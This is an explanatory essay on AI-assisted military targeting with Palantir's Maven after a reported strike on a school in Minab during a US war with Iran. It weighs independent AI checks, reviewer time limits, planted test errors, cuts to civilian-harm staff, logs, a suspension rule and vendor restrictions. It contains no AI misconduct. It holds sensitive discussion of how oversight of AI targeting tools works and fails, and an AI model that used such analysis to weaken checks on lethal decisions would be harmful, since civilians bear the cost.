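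If a language model does the checking, its output needs checking too. In Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, sources describe a false report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. A model that writes "this building is a school" or "this building is not a school" should have to attach the image or listing the statement is based on, so that a person can check it.

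### What Palantir and Centcom changed after Minab

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it comes from one unnamed person and includes no figures for how many of the anomalies were real errors, how many false alarms there were or how many errors the software missed.

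The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reported in September 2026 that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Centcom has added more public sources on civilian activity and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. 72news.ru lists much the same changes, citing the Russian agency RIA Novosti, which credits Bloomberg. The Yeshiva World also cites Bloomberg, so the two accounts probably come from the same Bloomberg report and should not count as independent confirmation.

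The rules for refreshing targets may matter most, since they address the step that commanders skipped. It is unclear whether an old record now blocks a strike or only produces a better warning. Pentagon officials say that Maven cannot correct the authoritative database by itself. If an analyst using Maven discovers that a barracks has become a clinic, someone still has to change the entry, or the next person to draw up a target list may still see it listed as a barracks. Some defence officials warn privately that the chance of another Minab remains high, according to 72news.ru.

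### Is an AI check independent?

An AI check that reads the same file as the analyst can find contradictions in it, such as a football pitch at a "naval facility", but it can't find facts that are missing from the file, even if the check uses a different company's model.

Palantir's functions provide a more independent check if they draw on the public sources that Centcom has added than if they only reread the intelligence already in the file. Even two public sources may share an origin, for instance when a map site copies a business directory. The instructions also matter, because software instructed to look for reasons to reject a target will probably search differently from software instructed to confirm that the file is complete.

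A force can measure how independent reviewers' and software's mistakes are by giving both the same 100 files, each with one known error. Suppose each catches 60 errors. If their mistakes are independent, the software should find 24 of the 40 errors that reviewers missed, for a total of 84. If it finds only eight of those 40, the total is 68. A commander most needs to know how many of the reviewers' missed errors the software catches. A developer who reports only the software's 60% score leaves this out, because the score is the same in both cases.

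### What reviewers see, and in what order

The ICRC recommends that users be able to challenge a system's output, cross-check it against another source and take account of its limits. Showing the age and source of each fact would help with this, but experiments on how people use such information give mixed evidence. Giving Israeli personnel more detail removed their extra caution towards the machine, which could be good or bad. West Point cadets gave weight to a description of the adviser that was unrelated to its accuracy.

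The display should therefore contain facts that bear on the particular target. A record needs at least the date somebody last edited it and the date somebody last confirmed who uses the building. With only one date, an analyst who corrects a coordinate in 2025 could make an identification from 2013 look new. If three reports rely on the same informant, the screen should show them as one source. A confidence score of 90% would be more useful if the screen also showed how often the system has been right about similar buildings, which a force can calculate only if it checks what it has attacked.

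Reviewers could also give their own judgement before they see the system's. At Minab, an analyst could have described the building from a recent picture without the label "naval facility". At five minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets this way would take about 83 hours, or one 12-hour shift for seven analysts.

In both the West Point and the robot experiments, people gave a first answer before they got advice. Neither compared this with giving the advice first, so they can't show how much the order helps. In the robot experiments, people still abandoned their first answer more than half the time when the machine disagreed. A better procedure would save the first answer and send any disagreement to another person, so that the reviewer can't switch without anyone noticing.

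### Limits on approvals per hour

Defense One (2026) argues that the Minab strike shows Maven advancing targets faster than people can validate them. At the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, a cell of 20 people would have the equivalent of 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, barely enough to open the file on a difficult target.

A limit would work best if it applied to each reviewer rather than each unit, because a unit can meet its limit by overloading one person. A limit of four planned targets an hour would allow 15 minutes for each. A force would then need 21 reviewers on 12-hour shifts to approve 1,000 targets a day, and only seven for the 330 or so a day that US forces averaged in Iran after the first day. Reviewing each target three times separately would triple the number of reviewers needed. Crews defending themselves against incoming missiles would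 need an exemption.

Giving reviewers more time doesn't by itself make them check more carefully. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions had time to spend longer. A limit that gives reviewers more time also needs to specify what they should check, such as the latest image.

The war with Iran weakens the assumption that every lost hour does serious military harm, though commanders may object that slower approval loses them victories. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former officials say that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military success, and cites the war as a case where that theory failed. Iran was still attacking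 US forces in the region nine months after the first strikes, although this doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

### Planting errors on purpose

A force could measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by putting files with known faults into their queue. Airport X-ray scanners sometimes test screeners in a similar way, by inserting a fictional weapon into the image of a real bag. The case for using this method in targeting rests on airport practice and arithmetic, not on results from war.

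The method can also estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors and also reject as wrong 14 targets that were not planted, there were probably about 20 real errors, and about six passed. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A misplaced decimal point in a coordinate would be a poor test of whether reviewers notice that a barracks has become a school.

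Small tests give imprecise estimates of how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. At 330 targets a day, adding one test file per hundred targets would produce 100 results in about a month and take roughly 1% of reviewers' time.

Planted errors may also keep people alert when the software makes few real mistakes. But nobody should be able to attack a test target. Each test file would need a lock that prevents staff from assigning a weapon to it, and the force would have to test that lock separately.

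### Staff whose job is to look for civilians

The United States had started to build a group of reviewers with their own sources. The Pentagon launched its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022, after the Kabul drone strike of 2021. Allam (2026) explains in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the programme called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were and detailed analysis of the risks to them. About 200 people once worked on the programme, some advising regional commands and others at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon established in 2023.

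The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, seven of them civilians and two military. These figures come from an unreleased Pentagon report that Turse (2026) describes in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Before the cuts, the centre had given basic training to 212 people from military commands, intelligence agencies, the State Department and elsewhere, and it expected to become fully operational by the end of 2025. Officials told Turse that the remaining nine may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

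The cuts followed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision to make "lethality" a top priority. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, says the department kept nine people because that lets it say it is following the law.

The centre also scrapped its database of harm records while developing an AI assistant. The assistant's stated purpose is to speed up assessments, which is sensible for an office with so few people. But if it mainly helps to assess harm after a strike, it does not replace the lost planners who would have mapped where civilians were beforehand. The old records would also have been useful for testing the assistant.

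It is uncertain how many lives the full programme would have saved. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. But some of those officials had helped build the programme, and it never operated at full strength in a large war. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says the programme's centre had very little time to show its value. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* blames Minab on human failures in maintaining intelligence and says the cuts probably made matters worse.

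Even at $250,000 per person, 200 staff would cost $50 million a year, about 3% of what the Pentagon requested for Maven for 2027. Authority may be harder to provide than money, since Centcom had also left its civilian harm team out of planning. A team like this can stop a bad strike only if it sees the target list early and a commander has to answer its objections before going ahead.

### Testing where the system will be used

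Maven's object recognition did much worse in snow and in green landscapes than in the desert, so a force should test each model on images from the place where it will operate. By checking about 400 random detections, testers can estimate the percentage of correct detections to within about five points, though rare objects need larger samples. The main difficulty is getting the images before the war starts. Testers should also watch officers use the tool under realistic time pressure, because even a good detector can mislead someone who doesn't know what it leaves out.

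Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg's March 2026 order moved oversight of Maven from the NGA to the Pentagon's AI office, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The same month, the head of that office demonstrated Maven at a Palantir event. This is a good reason to have testers who report to somebody else, though it doesn't mean that the office will test Maven carelessly.

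### Logs and a pause after grave harm

A log of what each user saw and did could settle one of the main disputes about Minab: whether a commander dismissed a warning about the record's age or waited for one that never came. Such a log costs little to store, but getting people to share its contents is harder. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reports that Centcom "locked down" the interviews from its inquiry and let only a handful of officers see them, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid another mistake.

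The US official who defended dropping the usual intelligence review told CNN that the incident needed investigators who had no part in the strike. That is a good reason to consider blame separately, but not to withhold practical findings, such as the need to recheck every fixed target that used to be part of a larger compound. One of CNN's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

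*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes that the military suspend an AI system in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An independent body would then review the data and approvals, and the government would have to explain the system's role in public. The proposal borrows the idea of an error budget from software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once a service has failed more than an agreed amount. A House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and weapon choice, but according to the article, the bill contains no automatic pause.

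A pause cannot protect the first victims, but one could have been ordered early in the Iran campaign. Within a week of the strike, two stages of damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, and roughly 10,000 of the campaign's 13,000 targets had not yet been hit.

Suspending all of Maven would have been too broad a remedy. According to the article, Maven supported almost all the US strikes in Iran, so the campaign would nearly have stopped, or staff would have gone back to slower tools that used the same false records. Suspending only attacks on fixed targets with old records would have disrupted the campaign less and dealt with the actual fault. When nobody yet knows the fault, a short, broad pause makes more sense. Either rule would give commanders a reason to deny civilian deaths and the enemy a reason to invent them, so somebody outside the command should judge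 the evidence.

### What vendors can refuse

Companies can also limit how armed forces use their products, but so far a single company's refusal has mostly led armed forces to switch suppliers. Palantir replaced Google in Project Maven, and ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude. Anthropic's refusal did cause some trouble for the Pentagon, which had to remove a model that was already part of the system. Several companies with the same terms would have more bargaining power than one.

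Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have protected the school in Minab, because people approved the strike. To cover such cases, the contract would need a term such as "no attack on a fixed target without a recent check from a separate source". The vendor would struggle to enforce it, because it may be unable to see what users do on a classified network and usually learns of a violation after the attack, if at all. Its remedies are to sue, withhold updates or end the contract.

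Vendors have more influence through the design of the product. Palantir could build Maven to keep targets with expired records off strike lists, although the Pentagon could ask Palantir to remove the block or could find another supplier. A simpler change would be to show users the limits of the contract. Marking each old record "not verified by Maven" could have corrected the false impression among Centcom's staff while they still had time to order a check.
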